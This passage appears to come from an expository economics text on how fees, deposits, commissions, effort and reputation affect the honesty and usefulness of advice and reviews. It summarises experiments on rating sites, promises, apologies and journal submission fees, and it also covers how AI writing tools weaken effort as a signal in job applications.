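A visitor who only wants to see salaries can click three stars without thinking, so milder reviews may not be more accurate. Marinescu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 639 employed people on Mechanical Turk, who received 20 cents for taking part. Some had to review their employer and others could decline. Among those who could decline, 67 per cent wrote a review without extra payment and 84 per cent did so for an extra 15 cents. An extra 5 cents made no difference. A reminder that reviews help other people raised the share to 82 per cent, though the statistical evidence for this increase was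 weaker.

With either the 15 cents or the reminder, voluntary ratings no longer differed detectably from compulsory ones. But each group had only about 50 people, so a modest difference could easily have been missed. The size of the original bias is also unclear. The draft reports an average of 2.30 stars for voluntary unpaid reviews and 4.02 for compulsory ones, but the test includes everyone in both groups, so the lower figure seems to count people who declined as giving zero stars. Without them, the average would be nearly 3.5. The published version of *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* concludes that voluntary reviews were more extreme and that the two incentives made them less so.

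### Whether the listener or the seller should pay

A reward can also change what advisers say, depending on who pays it and for what. Lafky and Wilson's *Experimenting with Incentives for Information Transmission* compared unpaid advice with three forms of payment. Its 176 participants played 30 rounds, each acting as both adviser and listener. The listener chose between two products of unknown value, worth up to $10, and a safe alternative. The adviser had tried one product and could send a rating of either, from 1 to 5. The adviser earned a tenth of the listener's earnings, so their interests matched when advice was unpaid. Sending a rating had a random cost, with a median of 38 cents, and reading one cost the listener 5 cents.

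An unpaid adviser had little reason to bear that cost. All his information would have been worth about 79 cents to the average listener, and so only about 8 cents to him. In theory, most ratings sent without payment should come from rounds in which the random cost was negative, so sending one earned the adviser a little.

Each form of payment offered the adviser $2. In one treatment, he received it if the listener read his rating, and she contributed 50 cents, as if three other readers were sharing the bill. In another, he received it as a commission if she bought either product, as a shop assistant might. In the last, he received it only if she bought the product he had tried, as a manufacturer might reward a customer for referring friends.

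The last two rows of the table are on a scale from 0 (choosing without advice) to 100 (choosing with everything the adviser knew, at no cost). The dishonest ratings include praise for a bad product, criticism of a good one, and any rating of a product the adviser had not tried.

| | Unpaid | Listener pays | Commission on either product | Commission on one product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who sent a rating | 37% | 61% | 63% | 49% |
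| Ratings that listeners read | 73% | 74% | 90% | 69% |
| Dishonest ratings (last 15 rounds) | 7% | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| Improvement in listeners' choices | 9 | 28 | 18 | 1 |
| Improvement after listeners' costs | 7 | −3 | 14 | −1 |

When listeners paid for advice, advisers gave the most honest ratings and listeners made the best choices, but listeners ended up slightly worse off than if they had never had an adviser. They paid 55 cents to read advice that could be worth at most 79 cents on average. If more listeners had split the cost, this arrangement might well have been the best for them.

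Listeners did best when the adviser earned a commission on either product, although their advantage over listeners with unpaid advisers was only marginally significant. This adviser wants the listener to buy something, so she should discount his opinion on whether to buy at all. But he has no reason to steer her towards the worse product, and his small share in her earnings gives him a reason to recommend the better one. Lafky and Wilson compare him to a waiter, who may push dessert on everyone but can still be honest about which dessert is best.

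The experiment favoured this kind of commission, because the safe alternative was worth less than an average product about three-quarters of the time. Most listeners therefore needed to know only which product to buy. Someone who has never owned shares and hears about a mining company needs to know whether to buy shares at all, and a broker's commission would distort that advice.

When only one product earned a commission, a quarter of the ratings were dishonest and listeners gained almost nothing. In theory, listeners should have learned nothing from advisers with this incentive. But most ratings were honest, and Lafky and Wilson calculate that listeners could have gained about 21 points before costs by making the best use of the ratings.

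Open commissions may also protect listeners against secret ones. Lafky and Wilson used their data to estimate how much a producer would gain by secretly paying advisers to promote its product. Its sales would rise by up to 17 per cent if listeners believed advisers were unpaid. If listeners already knew that advisers earned a commission on either product, sales would rise by only about half a per cent under the experiment's conditions, because these listeners were already suspicious of praise.

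Because all the advisers had equally good evidence, the experiment shows how rewards affect the amount and honesty of advice from informed advisers, but not whether rewards attract ignorant ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Quality vs. Quantity in Information Transmission* (2015), places the experiment closer to cheap talk than to costly signalling, because the cost of sending a message did not depend on what the adviser knew.

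### Rewards and prompts on rating sites

More reviews don't always lead to better choices. *Study Using Airbnb Data Sheds Light on Whether Incentivizing Customer Reviews Makes a Difference* (INFORMS, 2023) describes a large experiment in which Airbnb rewarded guests for reviewing. Guests wrote more reviews, and the additional ones tended to be more negative, but the reward did not affect nights sold or revenue. Unpaid reviews may sometimes provide enough information already. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model of voluntary rating to eBay data and estimated that after 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type more than 95 per cent of the time.

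Rewards from sellers are riskier. *Reciprocity through ratings* (Halliday and Lafky, 2019) found in a laboratory experiment that even modest payments from sellers to raters had large effects on ratings. Rewarding sellers for good ratings can also cause problems, because it gives them a reason to manipulate the scores. In an example from the theoretical paper *Suspicious Perfection* (2026), a site gives sellers a bonus for reaching 4.8 stars. So many weak sellers then manipulate their ratings to reach 4.8 that only 32 per cent of sellers with that rating are of high quality, compared with 52 per cent of those with 4.7.

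A site may be able to get more ratings without paying for them. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, studied what happened when Airbnb hid each review until the other party had written one too. People wrote more reviews, partly out of curiosity about the other party's review, and ratings fell because people retaliated less and returned fewer favours.

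Making advice easier to give can greatly increase how many people give it. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) ran an online market in which people chose between two paid quizzes and a safe payment. Of those who took a quiz, 97 per cent rated it without being paid to, probably because the request appeared as soon as they finished and took almost no effort. Ratings raised earnings when one quiz was easier for everybody. When people under 30 did better at one quiz and people over 50 at the other, average ratings left overall earnings unchanged and favoured whichever group the early ratings suited. Showing each age group only its own ratings did raise earnings. A bonus for raters could hardly have helped there, since almost everyone was already rating.

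## How listeners respond to advice that was costly to give

A fee that drives away unreliable advisers helps a listener only if she then gives the remaining advice more weight. She can go wrong by ignoring such a fee, or by trusting advice more because of a cost that is unrelated to the adviser's reliability.

The investor in the earlier example is right 75 per cent of the time on her own. Half of her advisers are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half only 50 per cent, so she ignores free advice, which is right 70 per cent of the time on average. If a fee deters the weaker half from speaking, she gets good advice on half of her decisions. Following it would make her right 82.5 per cent of the time overall, but if she keeps ignoring advice out of habit, she stays at 75 per cent. If the weaker advisers earn a commission and pay the fee too, paid advice is no better than free advice.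 If she then follows it because the advisers paid to give it, she does worse than she would alone.

### Promises that took effort to send

Testing whether listeners trust costly messages too much requires measuring both their trust and the senders' reliability. Bradley (2024) measured both for promises in *Real-effort and Communication*. He had noticed in another experiment that the messages people trusted most were longer and more detailed than those they trusted least, and contained fewer mistakes. He wondered whether readers were responding to the senders' effort.

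In one experiment, 204 people hired through Mechanical Turk played a trust game. The listener had 16 tokens, which she could split equally with the sender or hand over to his control. If she handed them over, the total grew to 24, and he either split it equally or kept it all. Before she decided, he could promise to share. The promise always had the same wording, but to send it he had to drag 0, 1, 3, 8 or 20 on-screen sliders to set positions. Twenty sliders took about a minute. Each participant faced only one of the five slider counts, playing once as sender and five times as listener.

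However many sliders a promise required, listeners were more likely to hand over control after a promise than after silence. Among promises that required at least one slider, each extra slider raised the share of listeners who handed over control by about 0.6 percentage points, or nearly 12 points between 1 slider and 20. With free promises included, the trend was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. Senders who had done more work were no more likely to keep their promises, and the listeners told Bradley they didn't expect them to be.

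Listeners' stated beliefs are consistent with the senders' payoffs. If the listener hands over control, a sender who means to share gains 4 tokens (12 instead of 8), while one who means to keep everything gains 16. A flat cost should therefore deter honest senders first, unless they care about more than money. The sliders were probably too small a burden to deter anyone, since the median participant would not have given up a single token to skip them.

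Bradley suggests that listeners handed over control partly out of consideration for a sender who had gone to some trouble. Another possibility is that they became slightly more optimistic about sharing. A listener who cares only about her own earnings should hand over control if she thinks the chance of sharing is above two-thirds, because two-thirds of 12 is 8. If she is already close to that point, a slight rise in optimism is enough to change her decision, yet it could easily go unnoticed in the average beliefs of about 40 people per level. Bradley calls the evidence somewhat weak because it relies on treating the lack of a significant difference in beliefs as no difference.

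Bradley's second experiment, with 103 people, used 1 or 8 sliders. In some rounds a random device replaced the sender's decision after he had sent his promise, and the listener knew this when she made her choice. She could then learn nothing about her earnings from the promise, so if effort still made her more willing to hand over control, the reason would have to be consideration for the sender. Effort had no significant effect in these rounds. But listeners also failed to respond to effort when the sender kept control, and they didn't trust promises more than silence. The experiment therefore failed to reproduce the result Bradley wanted to explain, and he suspects that the random device confused people. A modest effect would also have been hard to detect. Based on the trend in the first experiment, going from 1 slider to 8 should raise trust by only about 4 percentage points.

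Bradley's senders, like the players in Düsseldorf, were promising something they could make true themselves, so dragging sliders could show at most how much they wanted the listener to trust them. But an adviser's effort may improve what he knows, as the retired accountant's evenings with the company's accounts do, and Bradley's results are not evidence against trusting that kind of effort. They are more relevant to effort spent delivering advice, such as a salesman's repeated phone calls. Consideration for the adviser may also matter less than consideration for Bradley's senders did, since a listener who follows a recommendation usually gives the adviser nothing. A broker on commission is an exception, and his client may buy partly because the broker has been so attentive.

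### Costly apologies

An apology, like a promise, is easy to fake. Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, worked out when a cost would make one believable. Suppose a person has wronged a friend and gained *e* by it. If he did it by accident, he wants to keep the friendship, and each future dealing is worth *g* to him. If he did it on purpose, he wants only to be forgiven so that he can gain *e* again. The friendship survives from one dealing to the next with probability *w*, so he can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) more dealings. Only the sincere friend will make an apology that costs *a* if

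*e* < *a* < *gw*/(1 − *w*).

If *w* is 0.9, he can expect nine more dealings. If each is worth 1 and he gained 3 from the wrong, an apology that costs between 3 and 9 separates the two kinds of friend.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested whether people regard costly apologies as more sincere. Sixty Japanese students read about a friend who had kept their electronic dictionary for a week. The friend either just apologised or also bought them lunch, and those who read about the lunch rated the apology 0.88 standard deviations more sincere. The lunch might have put them in a better mood, so another 77 students read stories in which the cost did the victim no good. In one, the friend changed a flight to apologise sooner. Students again rated the costly apologies more sincere, by 1.04 standard deviations.

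In a third experiment, 42 students learned that a partner had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and given them 200. All then received the same handwritten apology. Half believed it had cost the partner 500 yen, paid to the experimenter, and half believed it had been free. The costly apology again seemed more sincere, and only 1 of the 21 students who received it sent a complaint, compared with 7 of the 21 who received the free one. However, the students believed that the 500 yen bought the right to compose a message, while free apologies came from a list of stock phrases, so they may have been responding to a personal message as well as to its price.

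The effect also appears outside Japan. Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues (2012), in *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?*, asked people in Chile, China, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States to imagine that a friend had wronged them and apologised. In all seven countries, and among Buddhists, Christians and Muslims, people thought costly apologies were significantly more sincere. But a token cost may not be enough. Imada and co-authors (2023) found that adding a trivial payment to a verbal apology did not necessarily change how sincere it seemed.

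People can also believe that an apology is sincere without forgiving the person who made it. Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) gave 790 Japanese workers stories to imagine themselves in. In one, a friend's text messages got them into trouble with their boss, and the friend either travelled for more than two hours that night to apologise or waited until they next met. The cost of the apology had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.48 with how sincere it seemed, depending on whether the friend had meant harm, but only 0.21 to 0.30 with willingness to forgive. Similarly, a listener might believe that an adviser means well but still not buy the mining shares he recommends, which would be sensible if the adviser knows nothing about mining.

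In all these experiments the offenders were imaginary, so the researchers could not check whether costly apologies were really more sincere. There is some evidence from the apologiser's side. Ohtsubo and Yagi (2014) asked 529 people, and then another 311, to imagine having wronged a real friend. People were more willing to cancel plans to apologise if they valued the friendship more. But an offender may also value a relationship because he wants something from the victim.

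### Effort that is meant to help

Bradley's sliders didn't help the listener, but an adviser may also put effort into making his information easier to use. *Sensorimotor communication fosters trust and generosity* (McEllin and Michael, 2022) reports four online experiments on this kind of effort, three with 72 people and one with 64. Participants had to pick the correct box of two on a screen as fast as they could, while a partner who knew the answer dragged a marker towards it. Some partners took a curved path that gave the answer away early. Others went straight across and turned only near the end, which looked like less effort. In some rounds participants already knew the answer, so the curve didn't help them, but they believed their partner was unaware of this. The partners were in fact computer programs.

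In the second experiment, participants decided how many of 10 points to invest with the partner, who would receive triple that amount and could return some of it. They invested more with partners who had taken the curved path, and the increase was about the same whether or not the curve had helped. The effect grew in the third experiment, where the investments determined 90 per cent of the bonus participants expected. In the fourth, some participants saw an obstacle that forced the partner to take the curved path. The curve was just as informative but no longer voluntary, and it raised investment by only 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 when the partner had chosen it.

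In the first experiment, where participants could only give points away, they gave more if the curve had helped them. Gifts therefore depended partly on the benefit received, while investments depended more on the partner's willingness to help. This agrees with the models in which a sacrifice shows concern for the recipient, but the experiments can't show whether the trust was justified, because the partner was a program and had no concern for anyone. Participants also had no reason to doubt that the partner knew the answer. They came to see him as considerate and trusted him with money, but this doesn't show that they would trust his opinion of a mining company.

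### Whether listeners punish false reports

Giving honest advice can require little sacrifice if liars suffer for their lies, as a weak sparrow does when it displays a strong bird's bib. Among people, the penalty is often a loss of trust, which works only if listeners notice lies and treat liars worse. In *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, Fonseca and Peters tested both conditions with 160 students at the University of Exeter.

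Each student played 24 rounds as an investor with 10 units of money. The investor sent some to an agent, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the agent returned a share set by a strategy that an earlier participant had written. The investor then wrote a message for the next person to deal with that agent, stating the amounts sent and returned. In each group of eight, the four investors who earned the most received a £2 bonus, which gave investors a reason to mislead one another. Thirty-six per cent of the messages were false.

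Readers rated each message's accuracy from 0 to 100, once on reading it and again after dealing with the agent. In the later ratings, true messages scored 21 to 34 points higher than most kinds of lie. However, readers believed lies that made an untrustworthy agent look even worse than he was about as much as they believed the truth. Counting a rating above 50 as belief, readers classified 62 per cent of messages correctly. Fonseca and Peters point out that this is significantly better than chance, but a reader who believed every message would have done just as well, because about 64 per cent of them were true.

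At the end, each student could invest up to 10 units with the sender of the last message he had received. The table shows the average amounts invested.

| Last message | About a trustworthy agent | About an untrustworthy agent |
|---|---|---|
| True | 5.85 | 2.80 |
| Too favourable | 4.00 | 4.36 |
| Too harsh | 3.46 | 5.00 |

Authors who had honestly warned about a bad agent received the least, even less than those who had falsely praised one, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. Only 58 of these messages were lies, and the figures of 4.00 and 5.00 come from three and five cases. A reader who was certain that a message was accurate invested about 2 units more in its author than one who was certain that it was false. Good news had a larger effect, as an author who reported that the agent had returned half of the money instead of none received about 2.9 units more,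 even after allowing for how accurate the reader thought the message was and how much he had earned.

In an earlier study, 82 people made similar decisions without real money at stake, and they did penalise most lies. For example, they sent about 1.5 tokens less to someone who had falsely praised an untrustworthy agent than to someone who had told the truth about him. But here too, they sent about one token less to someone who had honestly given bad news than to someone who had honestly given good news.

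If people treat advisers this way outside the laboratory, the lying cost in Kartik's model may be small, and an adviser with bad news may even lose by telling the truth. The retired accountant who warns a stranger against the mining shares could end up less popular with her than the shareholder who recommends them. False warnings are also harder to expose than false praise, because someone who heeds a warning about an agent never finds out how he would have behaved, although a stranger warned against shares can still watch their price. Fonseca and Peters caution that their second study had too few lies in the final round to support firm conclusions, and that they did not test whether the prospect of losing trust makes people lie less.

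### How slowly people revise their opinion of an adviser

Even a listener who wants to reward good advisers has to identify them. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) gave 307 people in Toulouse a task in which an adviser's first message contained a clue to his quality. Participants guessed the colour of a ball from a jar of ten, either six or seven of them green and the rest blue. In the simplest version, they had one computerised adviser, equally likely to be perfect or defective. A perfect adviser always named the right colour, and a defective one was right half the time. The first advice was free, and participants could then buy more from the same adviser about a new ball.

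With seven green balls, a perfect adviser says "green" 70 per cent of the time and a defective one 50 per cent of the time. After hearing "green", a participant should therefore put the chance that the adviser is perfect at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58 per cent. After "blue", the chance should be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 38 per cent. The gap should be about 21 percentage points, but it averaged 4.8 points among the participants whom the researchers asked. With six green balls, the gap should have been 10 points, but the researchers found no significant difference. About half of the participants never changed their opinion of the adviser, and roughly one in eight changed it in the wrong direction.

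Their purchases showed no sign of such reasoning either. A correct guess earned 500 points and the second piece of advice usually cost 5, yet participants bought it only about half the time, whatever the adviser had said first. Those who thought more highly of the adviser were no more likely to buy. Many participants always bought or never did, and the others tended to repeat their last decision if their last guess had been right. Participants generally followed the advice they received, especially when it agreed with the more common colour, but it hardly changed their opinion of the adviser.

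Listeners who respond this weakly could gain nothing from even a perfect filter. Suppose the investor who is right 75 per cent of the time on her own learns that an adviser has paid a fee that only reliable advisers would pay. She should raise her estimate of the chance that he is reliable from 50 to 100 per cent. If she goes only 23 per cent of the way, as the participants with seven green balls did on average, her estimate rises to about 61.5 per cent. She then expects his advice to be right just under 75 per cent of the time, so she ignores it, although it is actually right 90 per cent of the time.

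People may draw conclusions more readily from a fee than from the colour of a ball. The experiments on apologies suggest that people easily read motives into a sacrifice, whereas the advisers in Toulouse were machines that paid nothing and had no motives. Even so, Wilson's students underused messages that others had paid to send, and listeners in de Haan and colleagues' study gave burned money about the right weight only when the adviser's bias was small.

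Reminding listeners to think about quality might make them more careful. In Toulouse, participants who had to state their opinion of the adviser bought advice about 8 percentage points less often than those who did not. But the researchers ran those sessions in a different year, so the participants may have differed in other ways. Their purchases were also unrelated to the opinions they had just stated.

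## Fees, deposits and effort as ways to select advisers

Listeners who rarely change their opinion of an adviser, like many of those in Toulouse, depend on whoever runs the website or journal to keep bad advisers out. That person can charge a fee, take a deposit, require work or limit how often each adviser can speak.

### Staking money on being right

Suppose two advisers each gain 3 when a listener follows them. One is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. No flat fee separates them, because both will pay up to 3 and neither will pay more. Now suppose each adviser has to hand over a deposit, *D*, and gets it back unless his advice proves wrong. The better adviser loses it 10 per cent of the time, which costs him 0.1*D* on average, and the other loses it half the time, which costs him 0.5*D*. Only the better adviser speaks if

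0.1*D* ≤ 3 < 0.5*D*,

so any deposit above 6 and up to 30 will work.

Unlike a flat fee, a deposit can work even when the worse adviser earns a commission. If the commission raises his gain to 6, any deposit above 12 and up to 30 still keeps out only him. Deposits stop working once his gain reaches 15.

But a deposit also silences some honest advisers who could have helped. If the deposit is 10, an adviser who is 60 per cent sure of his answer to a hard question expects to lose 4 and gain 3, so he stays silent, even though his advice would have helped a listener who could only guess. An adviser speaks if his accuracy is at least 1 − 3/*D*, which is 70 per cent for a deposit of 10 and 80 per cent for a deposit of 15. If the listener is right with probability *a* on her own, a deposit of 3/(1 − *a*) keeps out exactly those advisers who are less accurate than she is. That deposit is 7.5 if she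 is right 60 per cent of the time and 6 if she is guessing, so deposits should be smaller for harder questions.

The table shows what each adviser expects to net by speaking. He speaks if the figure is positive.

| Adviser | Fee of 2 | Deposit of 7 | Deposit of 10 | Deposit of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 1 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Right 60% of the time | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −3 |
| Right 50% of the time | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −4.5 |
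| Right 50% of the time, on commission | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Right 50% of the time, believes it is 90% | 1 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.5 |

A deposit must be more than 12 to keep out the adviser on commission, but at most 7.5 to let in the one who is right 60 per cent of the time, so no deposit can do both.

A prize for correct advice can bring back some of the honest advisers. Suppose everyone pays 9 to speak and receives 10 if he is right. The adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time breaks even on these payments and keeps his gain of 3. The one who is right half the time loses 4 on them, so he stays silent. The adviser who is 60 per cent sure loses 3, which his gain just covers. A bonus for every contribution would not separate these advisers, because it pays the same for bad advice as for good. But a prize for being right also rewards correct advice that nobody wants. Someone who is 99 per cent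 sure that gold costs more than silver would make 0.9 on average by saying so.

### What a deposit requires

For a deposit to help, someone has to be able to tell whether the advice was right. A website could look up the price of the mining shares a year later, but a sound recommendation can still fail because the mine floods. Suppose whoever judges the advice is wrong one time in ten. The adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time now loses his deposit 18 per cent of the time, and the other still loses it half the time. The largest deposit that works falls from 30 to about 16.7. If the judge guesses, both advisers lose their deposits equally often, and the deposit is no better than a flat fee. With advice on a family quarrel, there may be nothing to check.

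For a deposit to work, an adviser must also know how accurate he is. The last adviser in the table pays a deposit of 10 because he expects to lose only 1 of it, but he loses 5 on average, which leaves him 2 worse off each time he speaks. If he speaks often, he may notice this or run out of money, but a stranger who writes once will do neither.

Academic authors are a discouraging example. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which the median author put the chance of acceptance at 70 per cent. The conference accepted about 25 per cent of papers. If it had taken a $100 deposit on each paper and kept it after a rejection, the median author would have expected to lose $30, while the average loss would have been about $75. Authors seem to be better at ranking their own papers. At another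 conference, their rankings predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

### When a fee measures wealth

The calculations so far assume that losing a given sum matters equally to every adviser. Take the earlier example, in which reliable advisers gain 4, unreliable ones gain 1 and a fee of 2 separates them. Now suppose the fee bothers a rich adviser only as much as a loss of 0.5 would bother an average person, and bothers a poor adviser as much as a loss of 5. The fee then selects advisers by wealth instead of reliability, because every rich adviser pays, including the unreliable ones, and no poor adviser does, however reliable.

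Adjusting the fee can't fix this. The fee would have to be above 4 to deter the rich unreliable adviser, but no more than 1.6 to keep the poor reliable one. A flat fee can separate advisers by reliability only if the ratio of the burden on the poor to the burden on the rich is smaller than the ratio of the reliable adviser's gain to the unreliable one's. Here the burden ratio is 10 and the gain ratio is 4.

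Whether a deposit can separate good advisers from bad ones depends on how much more often the worse adviser loses it. In the first example he loses it five times as often, so some deposit will separate the two as long as money matters less than five times as much to the poor as to the rich. But that assumes a poor adviser can find the money and afford the risk. Someone with $20 in the bank can't put down $30, however sure he is that he will get it back. Fourie (2026) similarly notes in *The Price of Submission* that a later refund doesn't help a journal author who has no cash today. A fine for wrong advice would require no money in advance, but a stranger could disappear before anyone collected it.

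### Advisers who keep risky ideas to themselves

Reputation can work like a deposit, even when nobody has chosen to require one. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) models an adviser, such as an investment officer, who decides whether to recommend risky projects. He wants the same projects as his organisation but also cares about his career, and neither he nor anyone else knows how able he is. Everyone sees when a project he recommended fails, but nobody finds out what a project he didn't recommend would have earned.

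In the numerical example, a success earns the organisation 10 and a failure costs it 10, so the adviser should recommend any project that is at least 50 per cent likely to succeed. Outsiders initially see a 50 per cent chance that he is able. If he followed the 50 per cent rule, a success would raise their estimate to 56 per cent and a failure would lower it to 40. Recommending a project that is exactly 50 per cent likely to succeed would therefore leave him at 48 on average, while safe advice would leave him at 50. Outsiders are fair to judge him by the average project he would recommend, which has a 62.5 per cent chance of success. But he knows when a project is worse than that average, so he recommends only those with at least a 52.5 per cent chance and drops some worthwhile ones.

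Lukyanov and colleagues show that an organisation can encourage an adviser to recommend borderline projects more cheaply by paying him when a project fails than when it succeeds. To make a borderline project worth $1 more to him, the organisation could promise him about $1.97 if it succeeds or $2.03 if it fails. But 63 per cent of the projects he recommends succeed, so the bonus for success costs $1.24 per recommendation on average and the payment for failure only $0.75, or 39 per cent less. Most of the bonus would reward him for projects he would have recommended anyway.

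Instead of paying him, the organisation could reduce his caution by promising not to sack him over a failed project, or by requiring managers to judge his decision by what he knew at the time. Removing all of his caution isn't worthwhile, because projects at the 50 per cent mark earn nothing on average and the organisation would have to pay to get them. In the example, the best policy lowers his threshold from 52.5 to 50.8 per cent.

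Confidential review can also help. If colleagues veto some of an adviser's bad projects before launch, and outsiders can't tell a vetoed project from one he never proposed, his mistakes damage his reputation less. At that threshold, vetoing about 5 per cent of the bad projects would make payments unnecessary, compared with about 7 per cent if vetoes were public. More review than that could make him too bold.

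An investors' website should not pay advisers for failure. A payment of 10 per failure would be worth an average of 5 per recommendation to an adviser who is wrong half the time, but only 1 to an adviser who is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so it would attract the unreliable advisers that a deposit keeps out. Paying for failure suits an organisation that has already chosen its advisers and finds them too timid. Even then the model may not apply, since an adviser who privately knows his own ability may recommend too many risky projects instead of too few, as Lukyanov and colleagues note.

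Fear of being wrong can also make advice worse without silencing anyone. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, considers an expert who can either recommend an action outright ("get vaccinated") or say when to take it (which medical conditions make vaccination a good idea). The detail helps only if he is competent. In one of Davies's examples, the chance that he is competent is 25 per cent, and detailed advice raises the listener's chance of choosing correctly from 50 to 60 per cent. If the detailed advice works, her estimate of the chance that he is competent rises to 37.5 per cent, and if it fails, her estimate falls to about 6 per cent. Simple advice leaves it at 25 per cent whatever happens. An expert who would suffer more from the fall than he would gain from the rise may therefore give the simple advice, even though he wants her to choose well.

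A deposit would not have this effect if its return depended only on whether the person advised made the right choice. With a deposit of 10, the adviser would lose 5 on average by giving simple advice and 4 by giving detailed advice, so he would have a reason to include the detail.

### Submission fees at academic journals

An author who submits a paper to a journal is in much the same position as an adviser, because she knows more about the paper than the editors do and gains if they accept it. Many journals charge a fee to submit, so they offer a test of fees outside the laboratory.

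Fourie surveyed 500 highly ranked economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 of them, or 22.6 per cent, charge for each submission. The share is 68 per cent among the top 50 and 2 per cent among the bottom 50, and the median fee is $143. Of the 66 journals he could compare with a 2019 list, 23 had raised their fees and one had lowered its.

In theory, a flat submission fee could select good papers, because an author with a better chance of acceptance has more to gain by trying. But the usual fee is small compared with the value of publication. If publishing in one journal is worth $5,000 more to an author than publishing in the next one down, a fee of $143 would deter her only if she thought her chance of acceptance was below 3 per cent. Few authors rate their chances that low. Fourie points out that a fee selects the authors who value the attempt most, which selects the best papers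 only if authors with better papers value the attempt more. An author who needs one more publication to keep her job may value it highly even if her paper is weak.

The little direct evidence suggests that fees reduce the number of submissions without improving their quality. *A plea for fairer sharing of the true costs of publication* (Prevoo, Aardening and Wijk, 2020) cites a study of the *Journal of Bone & Joint Surgery*, where submissions fell by 33.5 per cent after it introduced a fee, but the characteristics of the submitted papers did not change. Fewer submissions would save the editors a lot of work, but if the fee had deterred mainly weak papers, we would expect those characteristics to change. One of the article's readers objected that the study covered a single journal for a short time, and added that the share of papers the journal accepted had fallen slightly, though probably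 not by a statistically significant amount.

A fee at one journal may also send papers elsewhere. Suppose an author tries up to five journals. If every rejected author keeps going, a paper that nobody accepts goes through five sets of editors. If half give up after each rejection, such a paper goes through an average of 1.94. Fourie concludes that fees save work for the profession only if some authors stop, try fewer journals or move to journals that ask for fewer reviews. He also says that his survey can't show what effect fees have, because it records what journals charge, not how authors respond.

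*Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) describes a proposal from some economists to refund the submission fee if the journal accepts the paper. The fee would then work as a deposit, but it would do little to separate good papers from bad ones at a selective journal, which rejects most good papers too. An author with a 20 per cent chance of acceptance would lose the deposit 80 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for an author with a 5 per cent chance. Another proposal in the review combines fees with delays, to avoid favouring authors who are wealthy or have permanent jobs.

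Many open-access journals charge only authors whose papers they accept, which gives nobody a reason to hold back a hopeless paper. Prevoo and colleagues, who work at Maastricht University's library, give the example of a journal that receives 1,000 papers and charges €2,000 for each of the 100 it publishes. It could raise the same money by charging €75 to submit, €150 for review and €250 to publish. Successful authors would pay €475, and rejected authors would pay the rest. One of their readers worried that unknown researchers would lose out, because they probably have to try more journals before one accepts their work. Waivers could help, and 88 of the journals in Fourie's survey offer them to authors in low-income countries.

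### When effort becomes cheap

Asking for work instead of money doesn't exclude people who have no cash. It filters out unreliable advisers only as long as they find the work hard, and technology can make it easy. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, use the term "mental proof" for an action that lets others infer something about a person's mind. A careful letter to an employer, for example, suggests the writer wants this particular job, because writing it took time. It also suggests she understands the industry, because someone who didn't could not have written it. If an AI system can write the same letter in seconds, the employer can't safely make either inference.

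Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that the damage depends on how AI changes costs. In the earlier example, only the expert wrote an analysis, because it cost him 2 and the novice 4, and each would gain 3. If AI halves both costs, to 1 and 2, both will write one, but a website can ask for twice as much analysis so that only the expert writes again. If AI reduces both costs to 0.5, asking for more analysis won't separate them, because it will still cost them both the same.

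The retired accountant's three evenings of work could also show that he cared about the listener. If AI cuts the work to three minutes, people who don't care will do it too. A website could then replace the lost effort with a fee, since a fee can also deter advisers who don't care. But a fee can't replace a task that showed expertise because only experts found it easy.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a price and a short written proposal. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job description and used click records to estimate how long the worker had spent on it. Before tools like ChatGPT, workers who spent longer wrote better-fitting proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job. Employers seemed to know this, since a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved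 a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250.

The average proposal took less than two minutes to write, which is short but still a lot to spend on each application when most fail. In jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement in tailoring was worth only about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took more effort were less well tailored.

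To estimate how this loss could affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-AI market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost work when employers had little besides price to judge by. Employers were slightly better off, because a 5 per cent fall in wages more than made up for hiring weaker workers. When a signal disappears, the listener may therefore lose less than the good adviser does, at least where many advisers compete on price.

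Real employers had other information to use. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used data on more than 5 million applications to study the same website after it launched its AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. Honest effort became much less useful as a signal, because employers couldn't tell letters written without the tool from those written with it. The fall was larger among employers who had hired recently, who may have been quicker to notice the change.

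Employers started paying more attention to workers' records on the site, and the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but their data end in September 2023, and the totals could stay the same even if different workers were getting the jobs. They suggest that this greater attention to records may favour established workers over newcomers. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect something similar. In their example, a student in a country without trustworthy qualifications could once have won a busy professional's attention with a thoughtful email, which a student at a well-known university didn't need.

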